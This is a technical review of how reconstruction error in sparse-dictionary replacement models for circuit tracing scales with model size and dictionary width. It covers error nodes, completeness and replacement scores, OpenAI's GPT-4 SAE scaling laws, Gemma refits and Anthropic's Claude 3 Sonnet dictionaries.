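# How reconstruction error in replacement models grows with model size and shrinks with dictionary width

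## Replacement models, reconstruction error and error nodes

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model arrives at a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. A researcher picks a prompt, replaces some of the model's hard-to-read parts with a much larger set of readable ones, and draws a graph of how the readable parts lead from the words of the prompt to the model's next word. The modified model is called the replacement model, and the original is the underlying model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed this version of the method at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and tried it on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

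The readable parts of a replacement model reproduce most of what the original parts computed. The remainder goes into the graph as "error nodes", which affect the output like any other node but can't be interpreted. The graph is a decent explanation with some gaps if error nodes carry a few percent of the influence, but half the explanation is missing if they carry half. Whether circuit tracing can work on the largest models depends a good deal on how large the remainder gets and how hard it is to reduce.

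### Neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Each layer of the model adds to this vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. In the simplest design, an MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the update it adds to the stream. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the neurons. An activation is the value of any of these quantities at a given token.

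Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation. The usual explanation for this is superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, so when features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature off the vector also picks up a bit of the others. This interference causes little error when features are rare. For example, two features can share a single number, with one pushing it up and the other pushing it down. If they hardly ever occur together, the sign of the number shows which one is present, and a function that sets negative values to zero (a ReLU) recovers each of them almost perfectly, whereas the best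 linear readout leaves half of the variance unexplained.

A sparse dictionary does the same on a large scale. It is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a dense vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands or millions.

### Autoencoders and transcoders

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, write the basic design as one pair of equations. The dictionary takes in an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ with $d$ entries and tries to rebuild a target vector $\mathbf{h}'$:

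$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}' = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}$ has $n$ entries, where $n$ is often at least 32 times $d$. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that the feature contributes when it is active. The function $f$ keeps most of $\mathbf{z}$ at zero. ReLU sets negative values to zero, JumpReLU sets values below a threshold learned for each feature to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it most strongly.

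When the target is the input itself ($\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}$), the dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE shows what a vector contains at one place in the model. It is less useful for tracing how a feature at one layer affects a feature at a later one, because the MLP layers between them are nonlinear, so one feature's effect depends on everything else in the vector. A transcoder avoids this problem by taking an MLP layer's input as $\mathbf{h}$ and that layer's output as $\mathbf{h}'$. Its features replace the whole MLP computation, so a researcher can trace influence between features in linear steps. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) built circuits this way in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* and noted that error nodes could account for the transcoder's error.

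Transcoders of this kind are per-layer transcoders (PLTs), since each one writes only to its own layer. They tend to produce redundant graphs. As Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, explain, similar features often appear at many layers, and the same concept then fills a string of nodes. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a feature read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the notation of Ameisen and colleagues, with $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ for the true MLP output there,

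$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Setting every decoder with $\ell' \neq \ell$ to zero reduces a CLT to a set of PLTs. Because CLT features also write to later layers, a CLT with $N$ features in each of $L$ layers needs $NL(L+1)/2$ decoder vectors, compared with $NL$ for PLTs.

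Training leaves the underlying model alone and adjusts only the dictionary, so as to minimise the sum of two terms:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert \mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{dec,i}\rVert\, a^{\ell}_i\right)$$

The reconstruction term is the squared difference between the dictionary's output and the real output. The sparsity term penalizes active features, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for a strongly active feature is about the same as for a moderately active one, so the sum is close to a count of active features. Earlier SAEs used an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to how strongly a feature fires. Shi and colleagues explain that training can lower this penalty by shrinking every activation, which worsens the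 reconstruction, so some of the error in those dictionaries comes from the penalty itself. TopK dictionaries need no sparsity term because $k$ already fixes the number of active features.

The two terms conflict because each extra active feature could improve the reconstruction but makes the result harder for a person to read.

### What an error figure needs beside it

Reconstruction error, also called the fraction of variance unexplained, is the size of the miss relative to the spread of the thing the dictionary is trying to rebuild:

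$$\text{error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{y} - \bar{\mathbf{y}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a dictionary that always output the average would score 1. Some papers divide by $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{y} \rVert^2$ instead, including *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026). That denominator is larger whenever the average activation isn't zero, so the same dictionary gets a score that is a little lower, and therefore better.

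An error figure is close to meaningless without L0, the average number of features active on a token, and width, the number of features in the dictionary, because a useless dictionary can reach zero error. One way is to give each coordinate of the vector two features, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. The residual stream of Qwen-2.5-7B, the open model that Der and colleagues studied, has 3,584 entries, so 7,168 features would rebuild it exactly. About 3,584 of them would be active on every token, and they would be no more readable than the raw vector. The opposite way is to give every activation vector in the data its own feature. L0 is then 1 and the error on that data is zero, but the dictionary is just a list of the data. Useful dictionaries lie between these extremes, and L0 and width show where each one lies. Ameisen and colleagues report all three numbers for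 their largest run on the 18-layer model, which had about 11.5% error at an L0 of 88 with 10 million features over all layers.

Comparisons of reconstruction error across dictionary widths can easily go wrong, because error also falls when more features are active at once. When Ameisen and colleagues widened their dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku, L0 (the number of active features) rose with width unless they also raised the sparsity penalty. Had they left the penalty unchanged, a fall in error would have reflected both the larger dictionary and the higher L0.

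Reconstruction error also depends on which activations the SAE is tested on. Der and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features and $k = 128$. The one trained on single tokens had an error of 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on vectors averaged over a whole turn of conversation. Another, trained on the averages, had an error of 0.097 on averages and 1.799 on single tokens, which is much worse than outputting zeros.

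Some papers report dictionary width per layer, while others report the total across all layers, which can be dozens of times larger. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on a 16-layer model, or just over a million features in total. Width is a setting the researcher chooses, as Shi and colleagues stress, and not a count of the concepts in the underlying model. Many learned features overlap, and some are dead, meaning that they never activate and their capacity is wasted.

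### The local replacement model

When trained transcoders replace every MLP layer in a model, small reconstruction errors compound. Each layer passes a slightly wrong vector to the next, so later features receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. The 18-layer model's replacement with the largest dictionary matched the underlying model's most likely next token only about half the time on prompts that Ameisen and colleagues had filtered to exclude easy cases.

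For studying a single prompt they therefore build a local replacement model. They run the underlying model on the prompt, record the true output of every MLP layer at every token position $c$, and subtract what the transcoders produce there:

$$\mathbf{e}^{\ell}_{c} = \mathbf{y}^{\ell}_{c} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}_{c}$$

They then add each $\mathbf{e}^{\ell}_{c}$ back in as a constant, and freeze the attention patterns (which positions each attention head looks at, and how strongly) and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. Every activation and output score then matches the underlying model exactly.

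The local replacement model matches the original model's output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the dictionary is good. A dictionary with no features would match just as well, because the error constants would contain every MLP output in full. The match also holds for only one prompt. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the error terms are specific to the input, so changing a word in the prompt requires a new set. The local replacement model stops errors from compounding, but it moves everything the dictionary missed into one error node per layer and token.

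What it buys is linearity. With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to each feature, before its threshold applies, is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An attribution graph is a drawing of those sums. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors, and the candidate next tokens at the output. The edge from an error node to a feature $t$ has the weight

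$$w_{t,s} = (\mathbf{e}_s)^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, \mathbf{u}_t$$

where $\mathbf{e}_s$ is the error vector, $J_{s \to t}$ is the linear map that carries a vector from the place of the error to the place where $t$ reads, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. For an edge that starts at a feature, the feature's activation times its decoder vector takes the place of $\mathbf{e}_s$, summed over the layers it writes to before $t$.

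Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. In the underlying model, the MLP computed the missing part of its output from the residual stream, but the graph has no features that describe that computation, so the error can't be traced further back. Ameisen and colleagues call the unobserved part of the model's mechanisms "dark matter". A 20-token prompt on their 18-layer model, which has MLPs in 17 of its layers, gives 340 error nodes, each combining everything the dictionary missed at one token and layer. In 2025, researchers from five organisations that had worked on replicating the method, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reported that in many graphs error nodes were too common for anyone to trace the important circuits.

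### Completeness and replacement

Ameisen and colleagues measure the contribution of error nodes with two scores, both computed from the same matrix $A$. To build it, they take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total absolute weight flowing into the edge's target. Each entry $A_{t,s}$ is then the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$, and every row that has any inputs adds up to 1. Because the weights are absolute values, a node that pushes against the output counts as much as one that pushes towards it.

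$A$ covers single steps. Its square covers routes of two steps, its cube routes of three, and so on. Adding them up gives the influence matrix:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The graph has no cycles, so the series ends after the longest path and the inverse always exists. Each entry $B_{t,s}$ is the sum of the strengths of all paths from $s$ to $t$, where a path's strength is the product of the shares along it.

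$B_{out,s}$ is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output passes through $s$. The walk chooses each next node with the probability that $A$ assigns to it, and stops when it reaches a node without inputs, which must be a token or an error node.

The replacement score $R$ is the sum of $B_{out,s}$ over all token nodes, which is the probability that the walk gets back to the prompt. The probability that it reaches an error node instead is $1 - R$.

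The completeness score $C$ asks a milder question of each node separately, namely what share of its input comes from features or tokens. It then averages the answers, weighting each node by its influence on the output:

$$C = \frac{\sum_t \iota_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t \iota_t}$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from error nodes, and $\iota_t$ is $B_{out,t}$ for a feature and 1 for the output itself. (With several candidate next tokens, the model's probabilities serve as weights.)

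A toy graph shows the difference. The output gets 80% of its input from a feature F and 20% from an error node. F gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from another error node. There is one path from the token to the output, and its strength is 0.8 × 0.75, so the replacement score is 0.60. The other 0.40 splits evenly: 0.20 from the error node attached to the output and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 from the one attached to F. Completeness takes the two nodes that have inputs:

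| Node | Influence on output | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Sum | 1.80 | | 1.40 |

Dividing 1.40 by 1.80 gives about 0.78, so the same graph is 78% complete by one measure and 60% by the other. "The error share" could therefore mean 22% or 40%.

The gap between them follows a rule. Summing the influence column gives the average number of steps in the backward walk, which is 1.8 here. Call it $T$. It follows from the definitions that

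$$1 - C = \frac{1 - R}{T}$$

and in the toy graph 0.40 / 1.8 is indeed 0.22. Completeness can therefore never be lower than replacement, and the two drift apart as paths get longer. Suppose every node in a simple chain gets 20% of its input from errors. Completeness is 0.80 however long the chain is. Replacement is 0.8 multiplied by itself once per step, which comes to 0.33 after five steps and 0.11 after ten. A dictionary that misses a tolerable amount at each node can still leave very little of a long computation traceable from end to end. Shorter paths are one reason to pay for a CLT.

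Both scores depend on pruning and the prompt as well as the dictionary. Researchers usually prune a graph before reading it, and Ameisen and colleagues count the pruned nodes as error, so scores from pruned graphs can't be compared with scores from full graphs. Der and colleagues found that both scores rose with the length of the conversation, but did not establish why.

### From reconstruction error to error nodes

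The scores roughly follow the reconstruction error, but the link is loose. Reconstruction error measures the length of the vector $\mathbf{e}_s$, while the formula for an error node's edge depends on how far that vector, after passing through the model, lines up with the directions that later features read. Even a short error vector can therefore do a lot of harm to the graph if it points the wrong way, and a long one does none if nothing downstream reads it.

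Der and colleagues trained an SAE on single tokens and turn averages together. It had slightly higher reconstruction error on single tokens than the ordinary SAE (0.167 against 0.162), yet its graphs had higher completeness and replacement scores. This is weak evidence, because the gap in error is tiny and the graphs covered whole turns with dictionaries at only four layers. In GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that skip transcoders (a variant with an added linear connection) lowered reconstruction error without improving the replacement score. Most studies still report reconstruction error, partly because measuring it doesn't require a graph, and for many dictionaries it is the only measure available.

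All of these quantities describe one dictionary on one model. Anyone hoping to trace a frontier model also needs to know how fast the error rises as the model grows while the dictionary keeps the same width and L0. They also need to know how fast the error falls as the dictionary widens while the model stays the same, and whether it keeps falling towards zero or levels off above it.

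## OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoders: error against width, sparsity and model size

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published the first measurements of both trends in June 2024, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on GPT-4, smaller models from the same family and GPT-2 small, then fitted a formula for reconstruction error as a function of width and sparsity. According to the fit, error falls slowly as a GPT-4 dictionary widens, and with 32 active features it levels off at about 20% of the variance. They also found that larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

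Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic had fitted scaling laws to dictionaries two months earlier, but their loss combined reconstruction with sparsity. Gao and colleagues held L0, the number of active features, fixed, which separates its effect from that of width.

### Training the dictionaries

The scaling laws describe TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features in advance. Gao and colleagues trained the SAEs on the residual stream, at layer 8 of 12 in the open model GPT-2 small and five-sixths of the way through the GPT-4 family models. For the GPT-4 family, they wanted a layer that holds many features but doesn't yet specialise in predicting the next token. They scaled every activation vector to the same length so that each token counted equally, and reported error as the fraction of variance unexplained.

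TopK worked better than the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty. With 128 active features, TopK's error fell faster than ReLU's as width increased. The results below therefore depend on the training method as well as on GPT-4, and a better method could improve them.

Wide dictionaries tend to have many dead features. In tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features died. Gao and colleagues started each feature's encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector, and added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. The extra loss increases compute by about 10%. Their largest dictionary had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its features were dead, meaning they had not activated in 10 million tokens.

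For the law relating error to width, OpenAI trained each dictionary until its error stopped improving, to find the lowest error the method can reach at that width. On GPT-4, the number of training tokens this took grew as roughly $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the width, so doubling the width took about 57% more tokens. On GPT-2 small the exponent was 0.6. The individual fits behind these exponents were noisy, especially for GPT-4. The trend must also break at some width, because otherwise the training signal per feature would shrink towards zero as dictionaries got wider.

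The team ran out of compute before the 16-million-feature dictionary converged, and they could not include it in a consistent series with the smaller ones. The formula's value for 16 million features is therefore an extrapolation. The plot of the joint law in the 2025 conference version of Gao and colleagues' paper has width labels at 10,000 and 100,000 features and ends before a million.

### The formula for GPT-4

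For a dictionary with $n$ features, of which $k$ are active on each token, the fitted error is

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

With the values that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, this becomes

$$L(n,k) = \exp(-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n) + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

The width $n$ appears only in the first exponential, which is the reducible error. The second is the irreducible error, the part that stays however wide the dictionary gets. For any fixed $k$ the formula takes a simpler form:

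$$L(n) = A\,n^{-a} + B, \qquad A = 0.61\,k^{0.26}, \quad a = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k, \quad B = 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The exponent $a$ sets how fast the reducible error falls as width grows. Most of $a$ comes from $\gamma$, the interaction between width and sparsity. With $\beta_n$ alone, extra width would barely reduce the error. Since $\gamma$ is negative, extra width helps more when more features are active. The positive $\beta_k$ alone would make error rise with $k$, but the interaction outweighs it for any dictionary with more than about 500 features. At 16 million features, doubling $k$ cuts the reducible error by about a quarter. The constant $B$ also falls as $k$ rises, though only by about 6% per doubling.

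At $k = 32$ the exponent is 0.163 and the constant is 0.20. A dictionary of 16 million features would have a reducible error of 0.10 and a total error of 0.30. Halving the reducible error requires $2^{1/0.163}$, or about 70, times the width. Lowering the total from 0.30 to 0.25 would therefore take over a billion features, and lowering it again to about 0.22 would take some 80 billion. By the $n^{0.65}$ rule, each of these steps also requires about 16 times as many training tokens.

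At $k = 256$ width goes further. The exponent is 0.25, the constant is 0.17, and halving the reducible part takes about 16 times the width. The formula gives these total errors:

| Width | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 1 trillion | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.17 |

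A dictionary with 131,072 features and 256 of them active has about the same error as one with 16 million features and 32 active. Going from 32 to 256 active features therefore reduces error about as much as making the dictionary 128 times wider. It also takes much less compute, but the reader of an explanation then faces eight times as many features on every token. The number of active features, $k$, also has to be chosen before training. When Gao and colleagues let more features through a trained TopK dictionary than it had trained with, error improved slightly at first and then got much worse.

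To find the width needed for a target error $L$, one solves the simpler form for $n$:

$$n = \left(\frac{A}{L - B}\right)^{1/a}$$

As the target approaches the constant, the denominator shrinks and the required width grows rapidly. At $k = 32$, a target of 0.25 needs about a billion features, while a target of 0.21 needs more than 10 trillion. A target of 0.15 is below the constant, so $L - B$ is negative and no width solves the equation. By this formula, reaching 0.15 would require raising $k$ to almost 900, even with an unlimited dictionary. Reaching 0.10 would require about 105,000 active features per token, which is far too many for a sparse explanation and far outside the range of the data.

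OpenAI guessed in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), its announcement of the paper, that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. By the team's formula, a trillion features with 32 active would still leave 22% of the variance unexplained at this one layer.

### How firm the constant is

This does not prove that the last 20% is unattainable. Gao and colleagues included the constant because it made the curve fit better, and they had not expected to need it. An irreducible loss makes sense for a language model because text is partly unpredictable, but an SAE's target is its own input, which a wide enough SAE can copy exactly.

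The clearest example is a dictionary that gives every activation vector its own feature. If its features cover every direction densely enough, the true error at $k = 1$ is zero. The fitted formula gives 0.27 at $k = 1$ and unlimited width, though the published plot only covers values of $k$ from 32 to 512. Such a dictionary explains nothing and is also impossible to build. If activations in GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries, were spread evenly in all directions, reducing the error to 0.1 this way would take roughly $10^{384}$ features. Real activations are far from evenly spread, but the estimate suggests how little the theoretical limit matters in practice.

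Gao and colleagues tentatively guess that the curve bends at the widths people can train because activations mix components with different amounts of structure, the least structured of which might be plain noise. They tested this by training SAEs with $k = 32$ on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries. Error fell with width at an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 small. At 0.04, making a dictionary a thousand times wider lowers the error by just 24%, so over a normal range of widths, the error from such a component would be hard to tell apart from a constant.

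The experiment shows that noise could produce the bend, but not that GPT-4's activations contain noise. Curvature in the arrangement of the activations could also cause it. Studies of open models have since looked at what the leftover error consists of.

The paper's other scaling law is a further reason to treat the constant as loose. In it, Gao and colleagues relate the error to the compute they spent on a dictionary, without training to convergence:

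$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Unlimited compute includes unlimited width, so one might expect the two constants to agree. The joint law's constant is 0.16 even at $k = 512$, the largest value it covers, and this one is 0.09. Both fits match their own data well enough, and they differ by almost a factor of two about what lies beyond it.

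### Later refits

*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits an extended version of the formula to TopK SAEs with roughly 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 features. The extension adds terms for $g$, the number of features kept when only the first part of an ordered dictionary is used. The fitted coefficients are very different from those for GPT-4. With $\zeta = -2.13$ and $\eta = -0.13$, the constant at $k = 32$ would be 0.08, well under half of the GPT-4 value. When the whole dictionary is used ($g = n$), the width terms almost cancel at $k = 32$, so the fit implies practically no benefit from width. The fit was close, with an $R^2$ of 0.978, but a fourfold range of widths is too narrow to show much about the effect of width. The result is therefore stronger evidence that these coefficients are hard to estimate than that the GPT-4 values are wrong.

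Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) report the largest refit in *The Geometric Wall*, using Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They point out that the law had previously rested on a single layer of GPT-4. Using 844 existing public SAEs, they fitted it separately at each of the 68 layers across the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to estimate a constant, so they left it out.

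The exponent depended heavily on depth. At $k = 50$ it was high near the input, dropped in the middle layers, and rose again to a peak about five-sixths of the way through the model. OpenAI had measured GPT-4 at the same relative depth, where the Gemma exponents were within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181.

The two exponents are less alike than they look, because GPT-4's comes from a formula with a constant and Gemma's from one without, and leaving out the constant makes the fitted exponent smaller. Zaher and colleagues added a constant at six layers where SAEs of at least three widths existed. At the three of these layers in the smaller model, the exponent rose from between 0.12 and 0.23 to between 0.38 and 0.40, about twice GPT-4's. The same measurements can therefore be fitted as a slow decline towards zero or a much faster decline towards a floor.

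Uneven training adds to the doubt about these floors. By the $n^{0.65}$ rule, Gemma SAEs with a million features needed about 60 billion training tokens to be as fully trained as the narrowest ones, but they got 16 billion. Undertraining raises the error of the wide dictionaries, which would make the curve seem to flatten early. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the floor persists at unlimited width.

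The variation with depth matters more for circuit tracing, because a replacement model needs features at every layer. If GPT-4 resembles Gemma 2, OpenAI measured it at a depth where extra width reduces error more than it does in the middle of the model. Dictionaries sized with the GPT-4 formula could then be too small to reach the intended error in the middle layers.

Gao and colleagues also restrict the law to small $k$, because reconstruction becomes trivial when $k$ is close to the number of entries in the activation vector. On GPT-2 small, the trends changed at $k = 512$, where width made much less difference and many features were active on a large share of tokens. Signs of this change began around $k = 256$.

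Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages in all their experiments and acknowledge that these may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Later tokens were harder to reconstruct than earlier ones, and they attribute this to the residual stream holding more features by then. If they are right, errors on the long prompts people give such models could be higher than the formula predicts.

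### Larger models need wider dictionaries

OpenAI trained autoencoders on models from the GPT-4 family, which differ in size but share a design and training setup. With $k$ fixed at 32, larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary widened (a worse exponent).

Gao and colleagues show this result only in a plot and give no exponents or model sizes. The plot covers dictionaries of around 10,000 to 100,000 features, on models whose pretraining compute spans about six orders of magnitude. Under the joint law, GPT-4's error falls from 0.53 to 0.43 as width increases over that range. The error axis extends down to about 0.2, so the smallest models probably had less than half of GPT-4's error at the same width.

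The width exponent is 0.26 for GPT-2 small, while the joint law gives 0.163 for GPT-4 at $k = 32$. At these exponents, halving the reducible error would take about 14 times the width on GPT-2 small and 71 times on GPT-4. A tenfold widening on GPT-2 small would reduce the error by the same factor as a fortyfold widening on GPT-4. The comparison is crude because the two models belong to different generations, the SAEs read different relative depths, and the two exponents may come from different fits. A large model needs a wider dictionary to begin with, and its smaller exponent means that the gap in width grows as the target error gets stricter.

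*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) compares ready-made SAEs for Pythia 70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and reports lower error on the larger models. The paper attributes this to differences in sparsity. The share of features active at any time was about 0.00026% for Pythia, 0.0039% for GPT-2 and 0.03% for Gemma, a spread of more than a hundredfold. A fixed $k$ would remove these differences.

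Some of the increase in error with model size may come from fixing $k$. If a larger model has more features active on each token, 32 active latents cover a smaller share of them. Letting $k$ grow with the model would probably reduce the increase in error, but it would also make the attribution graphs more crowded and harder to read. Gao and colleagues did not publish a version of the experiment in which $k$ grows with model size, so we can't tell from their data how much of the increase would remain.

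### What the missing part does to GPT-4

A fraction of variance is hard to interpret on its own, because the missing part may not matter to the model. Gao and colleagues therefore ran GPT-4 with the residual stream at the chosen layer replaced by the 16-million-feature dictionary's reconstruction, and measured how well the altered model predicted text. A normal model would need 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute to predict text equally well.

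The more common score compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole residual stream to zero. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on that scale, but zeroing the residual stream harms the model so badly that even poor dictionaries score well. The compute figure is much easier to interpret, and it suggests that the missing variance contains a good deal that GPT-4 uses. Among GPT-2 small dictionaries with the same $k$, lower reconstruction error meant less harm to predictions, and the relationship followed a power law.

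The 10% figure comes from replacing one layer's residual stream, which contains everything the model has computed up to that point. A replacement model replaces only the MLP outputs, but at every layer, so the figure doesn't translate directly into an error share for circuit tracing.

Researchers don't fully understand the part that the dictionary does reconstruct, either. Gao and colleagues found that many GPT-4 features did not yet have a single meaning when they looked at random activations and not just the strongest ones. On GPT-2 small, they also replaced every feature's activation with a prediction from a simple text pattern meant to explain the feature. In the best case, the model then did somewhat better than one that predicts each token from the previous token alone, and most of what the dictionary had reconstructed remained unexplained. Richer explanations would presumably do better.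 Still, a feature lowers the reconstruction error whether or not anyone understands it, so an error of 30% does not imply that researchers understand the other 70%.

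## Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries: concepts still missing at 34 million features

OpenAI's formula gives the size of a dictionary's error but doesn't identify the missing concepts. A month earlier, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had examined which concepts were missing from SAEs with up to 34 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time. Anthropic's interpretability team picked concepts that Sonnet clearly knew, such as chemical elements and cities, and checked whether a dictionary had a feature for each one. Common concepts almost always had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but even the widest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

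### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team's previous SAE paper had studied a one-layer model, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large one. Anthropic doesn't disclose Sonnet's size. The team trained the SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model because they expected to find abstract features there and because training takes less compute than on an MLP layer. The SAEs used the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty.

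Many of the resulting features were interpretable, and adjusting their values changed Sonnet's behaviour in the expected way. One feature responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme code, including misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not to typos in English prose. Forcing it to a high value on bug-free code made Sonnet predict an error message.

The three dictionaries differed a lot in how many of their features worked:

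| Width (one layer) | Dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The team used scaling laws to decide how to spend their compute. Training an SAE takes compute proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so a fixed compute budget allows either a wide dictionary with little training or a narrower one with more. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, describes the method on a four-layer model. The researchers trained SAEs with many combinations of width and steps and found the one with the lowest loss at each budget. On Sonnet, the lowest loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. The best width and number of steps also grew as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. The team used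 these trends to set the number of steps for the 34-million-feature run.

A dictionary that makes the best use of a fixed compute budget would usually still improve with more training, unlike OpenAI's fully trained dictionaries. If width grows faster than training steps as compute budgets rise, each feature gets fewer training tokens, which is bad for features that rarely activate.

The loss in these laws adds reconstruction error to the L1 penalty, and it can hide changes that matter to a reader. When Anthropic's researchers once halved the number of features and trained for twice as long, both terms changed by less than 1%, but L0 fell by 30%.

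Templeton and colleagues report that all three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active features per token. Reconstruction error was therefore at most 35%, but because this is a single bound for all three widths, it doesn't show how much the extra width reduced the error. The team thought that the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty did significant harm, regardless of how many features a dictionary had.

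The April notes contain a small test of whether error rises with model size. With 131,072 features and an L1 coefficient of 5, the error on MLP activations was 6.6% in a one-layer model and 12.5% in a four-layer one, even though the four-layer model's dictionary had more active features per token (70 versus 39). On the four-layer model's residual stream, the error was 16%, with 33 active features. The Sonnet dictionaries used the same coefficient and were at least eight times as wide. If their error was near the 35% bound, it was about twice that 16%. The models differ in much more than size, so this is only rough support for OpenAI's finding that larger models need wider dictionaries.

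### Dead features

Making the dictionary 32 times wider produced only about 11 times as many live features. Width alone doesn't explain this, since only 7% of the features in OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 were dead. In the Anthropic team's own earlier runs, fewer than 1% were dead. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the share of dead features, and the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes two changes that helped. The first adds a small penalty on features that don't activate, which gives them a training signal. The second sets the starting biases so that roughly 10,000 features activate on each token at the beginning of training.

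Some features counted as dead in the widest dictionary may also have simply been rare. Like OpenAI, the team counted a feature as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. A feature that activates on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of not activating in a sample of that size.

### Which concepts get a feature

To test for a concept, the team gave Sonnet a short prompt that ended with it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. They had Sonnet write an explanation of what each feature responds to, and a human rater decided whether any explanation picked out the concept as the most important part of the feature. An explanation that mentioned mid-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, but one that said "especially" Feynman just passed.

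They repeated this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other common meanings. To estimate each concept's frequency, they searched text similar to the SAE's training data for the name with a space on either side. This overcounts a few concepts, such as the element lead.

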